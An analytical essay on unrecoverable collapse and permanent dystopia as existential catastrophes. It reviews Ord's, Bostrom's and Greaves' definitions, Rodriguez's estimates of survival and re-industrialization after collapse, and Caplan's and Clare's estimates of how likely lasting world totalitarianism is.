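# Unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes

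## When a catastrophe short of extinction counts as existential

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone survives it. Human extinction is the obvious case, but humanity could also survive for a very long time with almost none of that potential left. In an unrecoverable collapse, humanity survives but never regains an advanced civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives but remains in a bad state that leaves almost no chance of a good future.

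The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into use in a 2002 paper. According to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, his definition covered the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so a catastrophe could count as existential even if people survived it. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". By potential, Ord means all the futures still open to humanity, including those that depend on technology nobody has invented yet.

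Under that definition, an existential catastrophe need not be a visible disaster. Ord gives the analogy of parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer that day, but the choice may determine the rest of the child's life. Similarly, if humanity could become far better than it is now, an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died as a result.

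In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) grants that extinction is a useful concept but finds it too narrow, because it leaves out similarly bad outcomes. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence, with no advanced civilization ever emerging again. An oppressive regime might take permanent control of the world and give most future people wretched lives. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can feed. In each case humanity survives, but the total welfare of future people falls enormously.

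Some philosophers doubt that early extinction would be so terrible, for instance because people who never come to exist lose nothing by it. Greaves thinks even they are likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as that terrible. Because a tyranny has victims, the argument for fearing a permanent dystopia depends less on disputed views about unborn people than the argument for fearing extinction does. The argument for fearing an unrecoverable collapse falls somewhere in between, since much of the loss is the lives of people who would otherwise have existed.

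Ord deliberately leaves vague how much potential must be lost. Most of it must be, but a remote chance of recovery may remain, as may some minor kinds of flourishing. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, loosely follows Ord and describes an existential catastrophe as one that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilization could realistically take. The word "realistically" matters because almost any future remains possible in some far-fetched sense.

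*Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* adopts Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's rough definition of a global catastrophe, which includes a disaster with 10 million deaths. Humanity could recover from most disasters of that size, so they would not count as existential. At least in theory, an existential catastrophe could also happen without a global one, if a society slid into a permanent dystopia without any sudden rise in deaths.

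### Ord's and Bostrom's classifications

Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction and failed continuation, and divides failed continuation into unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Formation Research, a group that studies how features of society become fixed, collects his wording for each.

In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the world to be that way and imposes it on everyone else. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard fictional example. Ord takes the regimes of Hitler and Stalin as proof that a state can become an imperial superpower while keeping extreme control over its own citizens, but he is unsure whether either man aimed to rule the whole world or had the means to build a lasting regime.

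An undesired dystopia has no such ruling group. Nobody wants it, but the structure of society makes it almost impossible for people to act together to change it. The EA Forum entry on dystopia cites an example from the writer Scott Alexander of a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the rules, but nobody can safely be the first to break them. Shortform's summary of Ord's book gives a less unusual example, in which economic competition to reach the lowest costs leaves most people in bleak conditions on very low wages.

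People in a desired dystopia are content with their world but wrong about how good it is. Ord's examples include a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion and one where humanity deliberately replaces itself with machines that cannot feel. This kind of dystopia is the hardest to recognize because nobody living in it would call it a catastrophe.

Bostrom had divided existential catastrophes differently in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). His four classes are based on technological maturity, the stage at which a civilization has come close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. The first class is human extinction before that stage. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, collapses repeatedly, or levels off far below what it could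 have reached. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that wastes nearly all its value and can't be repaired, such as a civilization of brilliant machines without consciousness. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them permanently.

Ord's and Bostrom's schemes group the same outcomes differently. If a world tyranny banned research because it feared change, Bostrom would call the result permanent stagnation. If the same tyranny exploited every technology within reach, he would call it flawed realization. Ord would call both an unrecoverable dystopia, because he classifies catastrophes by what remains afterwards rather than by how far humanity had advanced. Ord's division is more convenient for weighing evidence, because whether survivors could rebuild industry depends on fuel, knowledge and population, while whether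 a tyranny survives depends on armies, informers and heirs.

### What permanence requires

Ord counts a bad state as "unrecoverable" if entering it was "a crucial negative turning point" that shut off almost all of humanity's potential for a worthy future. The state need not be impossible to escape or last millions of years. An early edition of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, quotes his test in full. Every regime ends eventually, so the test depends on what tends to follow. If humanity, once the regime ends, is much more likely than before to fall into extinction or collapse rather than fulfil its potential, then entering the regime was an existential catastrophe. If all the old chances are still open, the episode was a dark age rather than an existential catastrophe.

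Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, argue that a catastrophe can be existential even if it leaves a slim chance of escape. They imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight hope of ever getting free. Bostrom's definition requires permanent loss, so it gives no clear answer in this case. Denying that the takeover is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, since people would have every reason to prevent it, but calling it one seems odd if humanity later escapes. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, if humanity does escape, it has gone through an existential catastrophe and then its opposite, which they call an existential eucatastrophe.

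Greaves turns this into a formula. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

where E is the expected value of the future beforehand, E(C) is its expected value if C were to happen, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. The term α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 percent but would also accept 50. In words: C must cost at least a large share of what extinction would cost.

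To illustrate the formula, suppose the future is worth 100 beforehand and 0 after extinction, and that life under a certain world regime has zero value. If people have a 1 percent chance of overthrowing the regime and recovering everything, the expected value after the takeover is 1. The loss is 99 percent of the loss from extinction, so the takeover easily qualifies as an existential catastrophe. If the chance of overthrow is 30 percent, the loss is 70 percent, which qualifies if α is 50 percent but not if α is 90 percent. Reasonable people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the second case qualifies, because they could choose different values of α.

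Greaves also distinguishes when a catastrophe happens from when people learn of it. If a dictatorship has made itself unshakeable but only its inner circle knows, the public may keep hoping for years, but the damage has already happened by the time they learn the truth. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what C would bring about rather than what someone could infer from learning of C. A temporary catastrophe might also destroy as much expected value as extinction would, for example if a sadist created and tortured an astronomical number of people within one century and everything then returned to normal. Greaves calls this case unrealistic and suggests that requiring permanence would exclude it.

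Three invented cases show what Ord's test does in practice.

The first case is a dark age of 500 years that ends in full recovery. Ord excludes new dark ages from his subject, which seems reasonable given how short they could be relative to humanity's future. If humanity could otherwise expect another million years, 500 years is 0.05% of that, though the suffering might still be immense. Excluding this case also assumes that "full" recovery means the recovered civilization has as good a chance of a worthy future as the old one had. If the recovered civilization had crueller values, or worse odds of surviving its own weapons, some potential would be permanently lost.

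People living through the start of the dark age do not know how it ends. Suppose they had only a 5 percent chance of recovery and got lucky. By the expected-value definition, their collapse was an existential catastrophe and their recovery was a eucatastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are stricter. They call a collapse irreversible only if the capacity to restore a viable future has permanently gone, and they hold that a low estimated chance of recovery does not establish this. Their usage preserves the ordinary meaning of "irreversible", but it has a drawback that Greaves notes for any definition that depends on actual outcomes, which is that nobody could ever be sure at the time that such a catastrophe had occurred. People deciding what to prevent have to rely on the odds.

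A world regime might last until an asteroid ends it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss nearly the same case, with a supervolcano instead of an asteroid, and place the catastrophe at the takeover, because once escape was impossible, something would eventually have destroyed humanity. This holds even if the regime lasted a few thousand years, a short time by the standards of the species. But it holds only if a free civilization would have had a good chance of surviving, by deflecting the asteroid or settling other planets. If the asteroid would have killed everyone regardless, the regime deprived humanity of the intervening millennia, not its whole future. And if the asteroid destroyed the regime but left enough people to rebuild with their old prospects intact, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe.

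The remaining case is an unrecoverable collapse, in which the survivors never industrialize again. Bostrom classes this as permanent stagnation. The survivors might number in the millions, and many might live contentedly. The collapse would still be existential under Ord's definition, because humanity would have lost nearly everything else it could have achieved, along with its means of averting the natural disaster that would one day kill it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery need not restore today's institutions or technologies, so a later civilization that looked nothing like the present one would still count. Rebuilding after a dark age of 20,000 years would also count as recovery. Such a delay matters mostly because it gives the survivors more time in which to die out.

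### Whether it arises, whether it spreads, whether it lasts

The most familiar route to an enforced dystopia is totalitarianism. In his 2024 rewrite of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare distinguishes it from other forms of autocracy by its demand for the complete subservience of the whole population, which the state secures through ideology, surveillance and mass violence. Stable totalitarianism is a regime of this kind that lasts many centuries, millennia or forever.

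Lock-in is a broader term for an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. According to Formation Research, a lock-in can be positive, harmless or bad, whereas in Ord's account an existential catastrophe always locks humanity into a bad set of futures.

Clare breaks the danger into three steps: a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate all or much of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. Collapse can be divided the same way, into whether civilization fails, whether it fails everywhere, and whether the failure is permanent. Evidence about one step is easily mistaken for evidence about another. Luisa Rodriguez's calculations about survivors and rebuilding, for example, concern whether a collapse would last, and are little help in estimating how likely one is to begin. Bryan Caplan's argument that foreign armies and troubled successions brought down past totalitarian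 regimes is also about duration. Totalitarian regimes arose in the twentieth century, but none has ever covered the world, so we have no direct evidence of how long a world regime would survive.

The answers also depend on one another. The chance of a permanent world tyranny is the chance that a totalitarian regime arises, times the chance that it then comes to dominate the world, times the chance that it then lasts. A global regime could be much more likely to last than ordinary dictatorships have been, because it would have no foreign enemies left to defeat it. Similarly, a collapse that doesn't cover the whole world is much less likely to be permanent, because a large industrial region that survives intact can help restart the others.

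## Calculating whether humanity would recover from collapse

After a collapse, the survivors might die out, or they might live for thousands of years without rebuilding an industrial society. Very few people have studied how likely either outcome is. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, published a study of extinction after collapse in 2020. She wrote a draft on the failure to rebuild between October 2019 and April 2020, but didn't post it until 2022. She defines civilizational collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems (food, water, power, transport, government) failing at once for more than six months.

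For both, she read what literature there was, interviewed experts and did rough calculations. She recorded how long she spent on each question, and the times are short. For example, she spent five to ten hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power, and one hour on whether scattered survivors would find each other. She called the study of survival a first step, which seems right.

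### Whether enough people would survive

The population would have to fall very far before humanity was in danger of dying out. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest number of people who could repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, and their population grew quickly despite higher rates of several genetic diseases. Rodriguez's estimate mainly accounts for genetic diversity, so a group of that size could still starve in a bad year.

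She worked through three cases, and judged for each how likely humanity would be to die out within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors at first | Other damage | Her judgment of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None (a pandemic) | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, with biological weapons as well | Fairly unlikely |

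In the first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere. If it did, people would live on what remained in shops, warehouses, grain stores and fuel tanks. She calls this the grace period, a term from *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's guide to rebuilding civilization from scratch. The supplies might keep billions of people alive for several months to a year. She expects violent competition to cut the population to 10 to 100 million, leaving the survivors a year to a decade or more to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Many would already know how, since one to two billion people are subsistence farmers today.

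The length of the grace period is one of Rodriguez's less reliable estimates. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she thought that if half the world's population survived, they would get through the food in shops and the grain in a week or two. A commenter on her study thought she was much too pessimistic about this case, because half as many people would need half as much food and could keep the better half of the farms, oil wells and power plants running. Another commenter replied that workers might not turn up at all in a pandemic that deadly.

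A nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years, would make farming much harder. In the models Rodriguez cites, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5 to 10°C in the Southern. Farming could probably continue in Australia and New Zealand, and possibly in parts of South America and central Africa. She expects mass starvation that leaves between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people alive. The cold would lift within about ten years. She also scales down an older fallout estimate for a much larger arsenal and gets lethal contamination of as much as 7.5 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. That could kill an enormous number of people but would leave most of the world habitable.

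With only 800,000 survivors, food would be less of a problem, because the leftover supplies would spoil before people could eat them all. But the survivors might be scattered in bands too small to last. If they lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez thinks many would find another within a generation, because roads, rivers and abandoned cities would draw people to the same places. She is less sure that they would want to, since fear of infection might keep them apart. She is also unsure how often droughts and epidemics would strike.

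Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, when 99.999 to 99.9999 percent of people have died.

### How much depends on independence

To test how wrong she would have to be, Rodriguez did a simple calculation. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

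0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. Fewer, larger groups give worse odds. With 80 groups of 100,000 the chance of extinction is 45 percent, and with eight groups of a million it is 92 percent. But in those cases the assumption of 99 percent is harder to believe, because nearly everyone in a whole city would have to fail to find food or water.

The calculation works only if what kills one group leaves the others alone. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of some single cause that kills every group. The chance of extinction becomes

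0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0503

which is about 1 in 20. That is more than 150 times the earlier answer, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Making the groups hardier or more numerous would hardly change it. Rodriguez states plainly that any correlation between groups makes her figures too low, so the 1 in 3,000 is best read as showing that separate local misfortunes would almost certainly not finish humanity off.

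Rodriguez thinks a single disaster is unlikely to kill every group of survivors, mainly because the groups would be spread around the world. Droughts, earthquakes and local epidemics don't strike every continent at once, and survivors with little transport would spread few diseases. She worries more about a world in which only one region, such as part of Australia, remains habitable, because a single disaster or war could then reach everyone. A nuclear winter would also affect all groups to some degree, and so might the shock and distrust that follow a catastrophe.

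Rodriguez doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could use weapons of mass destruction effectively. A commenter replied that survivors might regain access to such weapons before they restored treaties, stable governments or a chain of command. If so, a partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one. Rodriguez's study doesn't settle this, and I wouldn't expect a calculation about isolated groups to do so.

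### Industrializing a second time

People could survive a collapse without ever rebuilding civilization. In her draft on stagnation, Rodriguez starts from a deliberately pessimistic scenario in which people have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. She asks whether their descendants would go through the agricultural and industrial revolutions again.

Farming would probably return after a collapse. After the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago, it arose separately in several parts of the world within about 5,000 years. The leading explanation for this timing is that domesticating plants required a mild and stable climate. If so, farming should return quickly wherever the climate allows.

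The industrial revolution is harder to judge because it happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Nobody can tell from a single case whether Britain was lucky or humanity had been slow. The absence of a second case doesn't prove industrialization is rare, since trade carried British inventions abroad before anyone else had time to industrialize independently. Some historians think imperial Rome and Song dynasty China came close, and that growing markets would have been enough with better luck. Others think industrialization also required the resources of an empire, or an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

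Rodriguez turned this disagreement into two scenarios. In her best guess, industry takes 10,000 years on average to appear after farming, with a 90 percent range of 500 to 30,000 years. In the pessimistic scenario, Britain had only a one-in-ten chance of industrializing as early as it did, and the average wait is 90,000 years, with a range of 4,400 to 280,000.

But survivors could use what was left behind. Here she relies heavily on Dartnell, who supervised her work on both pieces, so his book is not an independent check on her conclusions. In her summary of the book, people can develop important technologies from very simple ones. A crude kiln can fire the bricks for a better kiln, which can reach the temperatures that metalworking needs. Wood ash supplies potassium for fertilizer, and crushed bones supply phosphorus. With farming at that level, one worker could support five other people,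 freeing them for other trades. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators. Some steps would be harder than before. Miners have already taken most of the easily reached volcanic sulfur, so survivors would have to extract sulfur from pyrite, which takes a fair amount of chemistry.

People can also lose a technology while examples of it survive. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without learning to make the material, and one group of Pacific islanders forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. Skills decay more easily in small populations, where few pupils surpass their teachers. Rodriguez replies that survivors would have books. She counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books are a poor way to learn surgery, but they could preserve germ theory and crop rotation,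 which would matter far more at first.

She then guessed how much each difference would speed recovery up or slow it down:

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

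Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster than the first industrialization. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years in her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic scenario.

The largest multiplier, the one for institutions, has the least support. Rodriguez calls her view of institutions very speculative, and property law and the scientific method might not survive a return to hunting and gathering. Without this multiplier, the longest recovery time in her pessimistic range rises from 33,000 years to about 165,000.

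### Whether humanity would last long enough

To estimate the chance that the survivors would die out before recovering, Rodriguez used a natural extinction rate from a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. They inferred from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000. Using that rate, she put the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 percent.

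Her figures are easy to check. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is

exp(−t/870,000)

This gives 99.99 percent for 100 years, about 96 percent for 33,000 years, and 75 percent for 250,000 years, which is roughly how long *Homo sapiens* took to industrialize the first time. Her 97 percent is slightly higher than 96, apparently because she used a formula that treats the date of recovery as random and did some rounding.

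The choice of extinction rate matters much more. The same 2019 paper gives a more cautious upper limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, based only on the record of *Homo sapiens*. At that rate, Rodriguez's odds in the pessimistic scenario fall to between 32 and 93 percent, and a fixed wait of 33,000 years would leave only a 9 percent chance of survival. The true risk is probably far lower, since the figure is meant as an upper limit. Still, the reassuring result depends on humanity's relatives and ancestors being a good guide to how the survivors would fare.

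The speed of recovery matters less than one might expect. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, thought that humanity would recover completely from most collapses within decades to a couple of hundred years. Rodriguez's slowest estimate is 33,000 years, but at the lower extinction rate, recovering in 200 years instead would change the result by only about four percentage points.

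The formula has two larger gaps. It counts only natural extinction, so it leaves out wars between survivors and any weapons or engineered diseases that outlast the collapse. It also gives the chance of surviving until a second industrial revolution, assuming that one would eventually happen. Someone who saw a 20 percent chance that a second industrial revolution was impossible would have to multiply the 96 percent by 0.8, which leaves about 77 percent.

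Rodriguez later became less confident. In the 2021 interview with Wiblin and Harris, she still expected recovery to take a couple of thousand years at the longest, though she worried about disasters with permanent effects. When she posted the draft in 2022, she labelled it outdated and warned that parts were probably substantially wrong. She now thought stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because of extreme global warming. Temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years, and if the heat made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, humanity could be stuck for millennia. She did not say how far this lowered her earlier estimate of 97 to 99.99 percent.

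### Depleted fuel and repeated collapse

The most common objection to the idea that survivors could industrialize again is that the first industrial revolution used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Much of the remaining oil, gas and coal can only be reached with advanced equipment. Rodriguez replies that a great deal of accessible coal is left. In 2018 one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal, which burns hotter than coal and is renewable, though making it requires a lot of forest.

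I find this convincing for a collapse in the near future, but less so for one that comes after another century of mining. Coal in one part of America would also do little for survivors in New Zealand who had no ships to fetch it. In a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Dartnell was less optimistic, judging that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at the least. A commenter on the draft argued that if fuel and minerals cost more to extract, the economy might never grow faster than the population, leaving people poor indefinitely.

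In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Rodriguez agreed that a society that rebuilt on coal might warm the planet badly before it learned to make solar panels or nuclear reactors. She considered this one of the most plausible routes to stagnation. She was less worried about phosphorus for fertilizer, since farmers managed without mined phosphorus for most of history.

A recovered civilization could also collapse again. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources for one recovery and perhaps several, but is much less sure there are enough for many. Each new civilization would have to survive its own dangerous technologies, and every further collapse would leave more time for a natural disaster to occur.

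An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that humanity has a 96 percent chance of recovering from any collapse, and that every industrial civilization has a 50 percent chance of becoming permanently safe before it collapses. Humanity's chance of eventually becoming safe is then 96 percent today, and a collapse would lower it to 92 percent. If the chance of recovery stays the same but each collapse halves the next civilization's chance of becoming safe, from 50 percent to 25, then 12.5, and so on, because resources run down, humanity's chance of eventual safety is 70 percent today, and the first collapse would lower it to 39 percent.

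In that second version, humanity almost certainly recovers from the first collapse but loses about 44 percent of its chance of a lasting future. That is close to the 50 percent loss that Greaves would accept as an existential catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the odds would halve. They might improve for a while if survivors remembered what had destroyed their ancestors and took more care. But high odds of regaining industry don't by themselves make a collapse a mere setback, because Ord's test of permanence depends on humanity's prospects afterwards.

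Those prospects also depend on what kind of society recovers. Rodriguez's odds cover only the return of industry, so a permanent tyranny that regained industry would count as a recovery. She set aside the chance that collapse would lead to an unrecoverable dystopia, which she hoped to cover separately. One commenter on her draft worried that a recovered civilization might have worse values than today's and then use AI to lock them in. Including the other obstacles to recovery, the commenter guessed that such catastrophes would reduce humanity's long-term potential by something like 10 percent.

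## What past and present regimes show about how long totalitarianism lasts

The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler ruled Germany for twelve years, and the Soviet Union and China both relaxed their control soon after Stalin and Mao died. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether this was inherent or accidental. If totalitarianism always ends quickly, he wrote, it probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. If these rulers were unlucky or careless, later ones could learn from their mistakes.

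### How the twentieth-century regimes ended

Caplan thinks totalitarian governments used far more violence than they needed to stay in power. They wanted to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state, and over 100 million civilians died as a result. A government that only wants to keep power can stop most of the killing and remain a dictatorship, as China's did after Mao. Caplan counts that as the end of totalitarianism but not of authoritarian rule, which he says has historically been quite durable.

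Nazi Germany is Caplan's clearest case. Once Hitler was dictator, he faced no serious opposition at home, and only a crushing military defeat removed him. He chose to fight the wars that ruined him, although his generals favored more caution. Caplan sees every reason to think that a less aggressive Hitler would have ruled for life.

Stalin and Mao were less expansionist, and both ruled until they died, but their successors changed the system. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave laborers and let anti-Stalinists such as Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn publish. His successors silenced public discussion of the party's past, but as they aged it became harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. In 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms led to much larger changes, the Soviet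 satellite states collapsed in 1989, and the Soviet Union itself broke up in 1991. China changed faster. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping had in effect privatized farming and reduced the role of ideology in daily life.

Caplan argues that communism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for it, not because it didn't work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. More ruthless predecessors could have kept the reformers out of power. The Politburo could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

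A totalitarian regime therefore needs every generation of leaders to be as committed as the last. Caplan thinks commitment faded mainly because freer countries existed alongside the totalitarian ones. People in the freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior party officials were the most likely to see this firsthand. A regime can protect its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting itself off, as Albania and North Korea did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, its economy and army fall behind, and eventually its neighbors can remove it at little risk.

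North Korea is a difficult case for the last step of this argument. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has handed power from father to son twice. The country did fall far behind its neighbors, but it also built nuclear weapons, so removing the regime would be very risky.

### What could remove these weaknesses

If free countries are what undermines totalitarian ones, a totalitarian government that ruled the whole world would be much more secure. Its officials would have no evidence that a better way of life was possible. It could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help, because "avoid all change" is easier to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as stable. Its main danger would be secession, since any new country might liberalize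 and make the others look bad.

New technology could help a regime with succession more directly. 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile lists better surveillance among the changes Caplan feared, but he gave it little weight. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without a camera in every home. Secret skeptics inside the party brought the system down, and ordinary surveillance would do little to expose such people. Caplan worried more about brain scans that could detect disloyal thoughts, drugs that make people docile, and genetic tests that could keep independent-minded people out of the party. A more ambitious state might breed loyal citizens or keep its leader alive. Caplan suggests that with good enough medicine, Stalin and Mao might still be in power.

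Rulers have tried this last method, so far without success. 80,000 Hours retells some cases from William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Kim Il-sung funded longevity research and received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the former president of Kazakhstan, spent millions in public money on life extension research, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink.

Caplan admits that technology has also worked against dictators. Fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organize. He still expects future technology to eventually provide what a stable totalitarian regime needs.

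### Caplan's estimate and the case against world government

Caplan puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next 1,000 years, and then last at least 1,000 years, at 5 percent. He calls this a guess, and gives four more figures to show what it depends on:

| If this happens | Chance of a 1,000-year world tyranny |
|---|---|
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to choose | 3% |
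| The same, but with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan's 5 percent estimate covers totalitarianism that lasts at least a thousand years, including a tyranny that ends after 1,200 years and is followed by full recovery. Under Ord's test, that would be a very long dark age rather than an existential catastrophe. In 2022, 80,000 Hours described the 5 percent as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism and reasonably argued that the risk of a perpetual regime is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would still end.

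The figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. If unification carries a 25 percent risk and the total risk is 5 percent, the chance of unification can be at most 20 percent, because 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. But Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means 60 percent, the total risk is at least 15 percent. Perhaps he had in mind a looser union in which countries keep their nominal independence.

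Caplan's estimates depend far more on political unification than on any technology. He expects unification to come peacefully. The European Union has already gone perhaps halfway to a regional government, other regions may copy it, and a global environmental agency with real powers could grow into a political union. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would begin as a democracy but would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian, which would leave no free country outside it. Bostrom also raised the possibility of one country subjugating the rest after a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would let other countries catch up too soon.

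Totalitarian movements have always claimed that the world faces a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert. Caplan argues that exaggerated fear of climate change or pandemics could therefore persuade countries to unite, and that their union could become worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. The writer Robert Wright had asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, to inspectors looking for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking. He concedes that if humanity were really doomed without decisive action, a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. In a 2008 blog post on Econlib, he said he had never lost a night's sleep over that risk.

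80,000 Hours replied that some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, because countries may be unable to handle some catastrophic threats alone. In a later version, Stephen Clare accepts that a totalitarian group could capture a strong international institution, and he leaves open how to weigh this danger against those threats. He suggests working out which threats need global action and which single states can manage.

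Caplan's rough figures suggest that uniting the world, rather than keeping today's number of countries, would add about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting totalitarianism over the millennium. To be worth having, a world government would have to reduce the risk of equally bad catastrophes by at least that much. But few people who want more cooperation want a single world state, and Caplan offers no estimate for a treaty with inspectors. Such a treaty should add much less risk, because it would leave free countries to provide the contrast that his argument depends on.

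### Clare's calculation

Clare takes the three steps of emergence, domination and entrenchment in turn. Emergence is the easiest to believe. In the data he uses from V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, about half the world's countries are autocracies, and in a fifth of all countries citizens can't vote for their leaders or legislators. Domination is harder to believe. At its peak the British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land and people, and in the mid-1980s about a third of humanity lived under communist governments, though not under a single one. A state with much better AI than its rivals might conquer them or threaten them into obedience. A totalitarian group might also take over a great power or an international institution from within.

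Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours lists foreign enemies, domestic resistance, and succession as three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes. AI might help a ruler counter each of them, including by enforcing the ruler's goals after the ruler's death. Clare expects surveillance to matter a good deal because it could stop people from organizing resistance. If Caplan is right that popular resistance was never the main threat, surveillance of ordinary citizens would prolong a regime less than Clare expects.

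Clare then multiplies three guesses to estimate the chance of stable totalitarianism. His estimate has changed a great deal. When 80,000 Hours announced the article in *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), he put the chance at "much less than 1%", and in the first version of the article he calculated about 1 in 30,000. By October 2024, 80,000 Hours had revised the article in response to feedback.

| Step | First version | Revised version |
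|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI gives whoever controls it a decisive edge: 10% | Technology makes entrenchment possible: 25% |
| 2 | A totalitarian state gets it first, or the first state to get it turns totalitarian: 3% | A leader or group tries to entrench its rule: 25% |
| 3 | The state entrenches itself forever: 1% | They gain a decisive advantage and succeed: 5% |
| Result | 0.003%, or 1 in 30,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 330 |

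The revised figure, which covers roughly the next century, is about a hundred times higher than the original, though no regime rose or fell in the meantime to justify the change. Clare says he is very unsure of all three inputs, and that the last is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist.

The revised figure is closer to Caplan's than it looks, because his 5 percent, spread evenly over ten centuries, comes to about 0.5 percent per century. But this agreement gives little support to either figure, since both are guesses and the two men are estimating different events.

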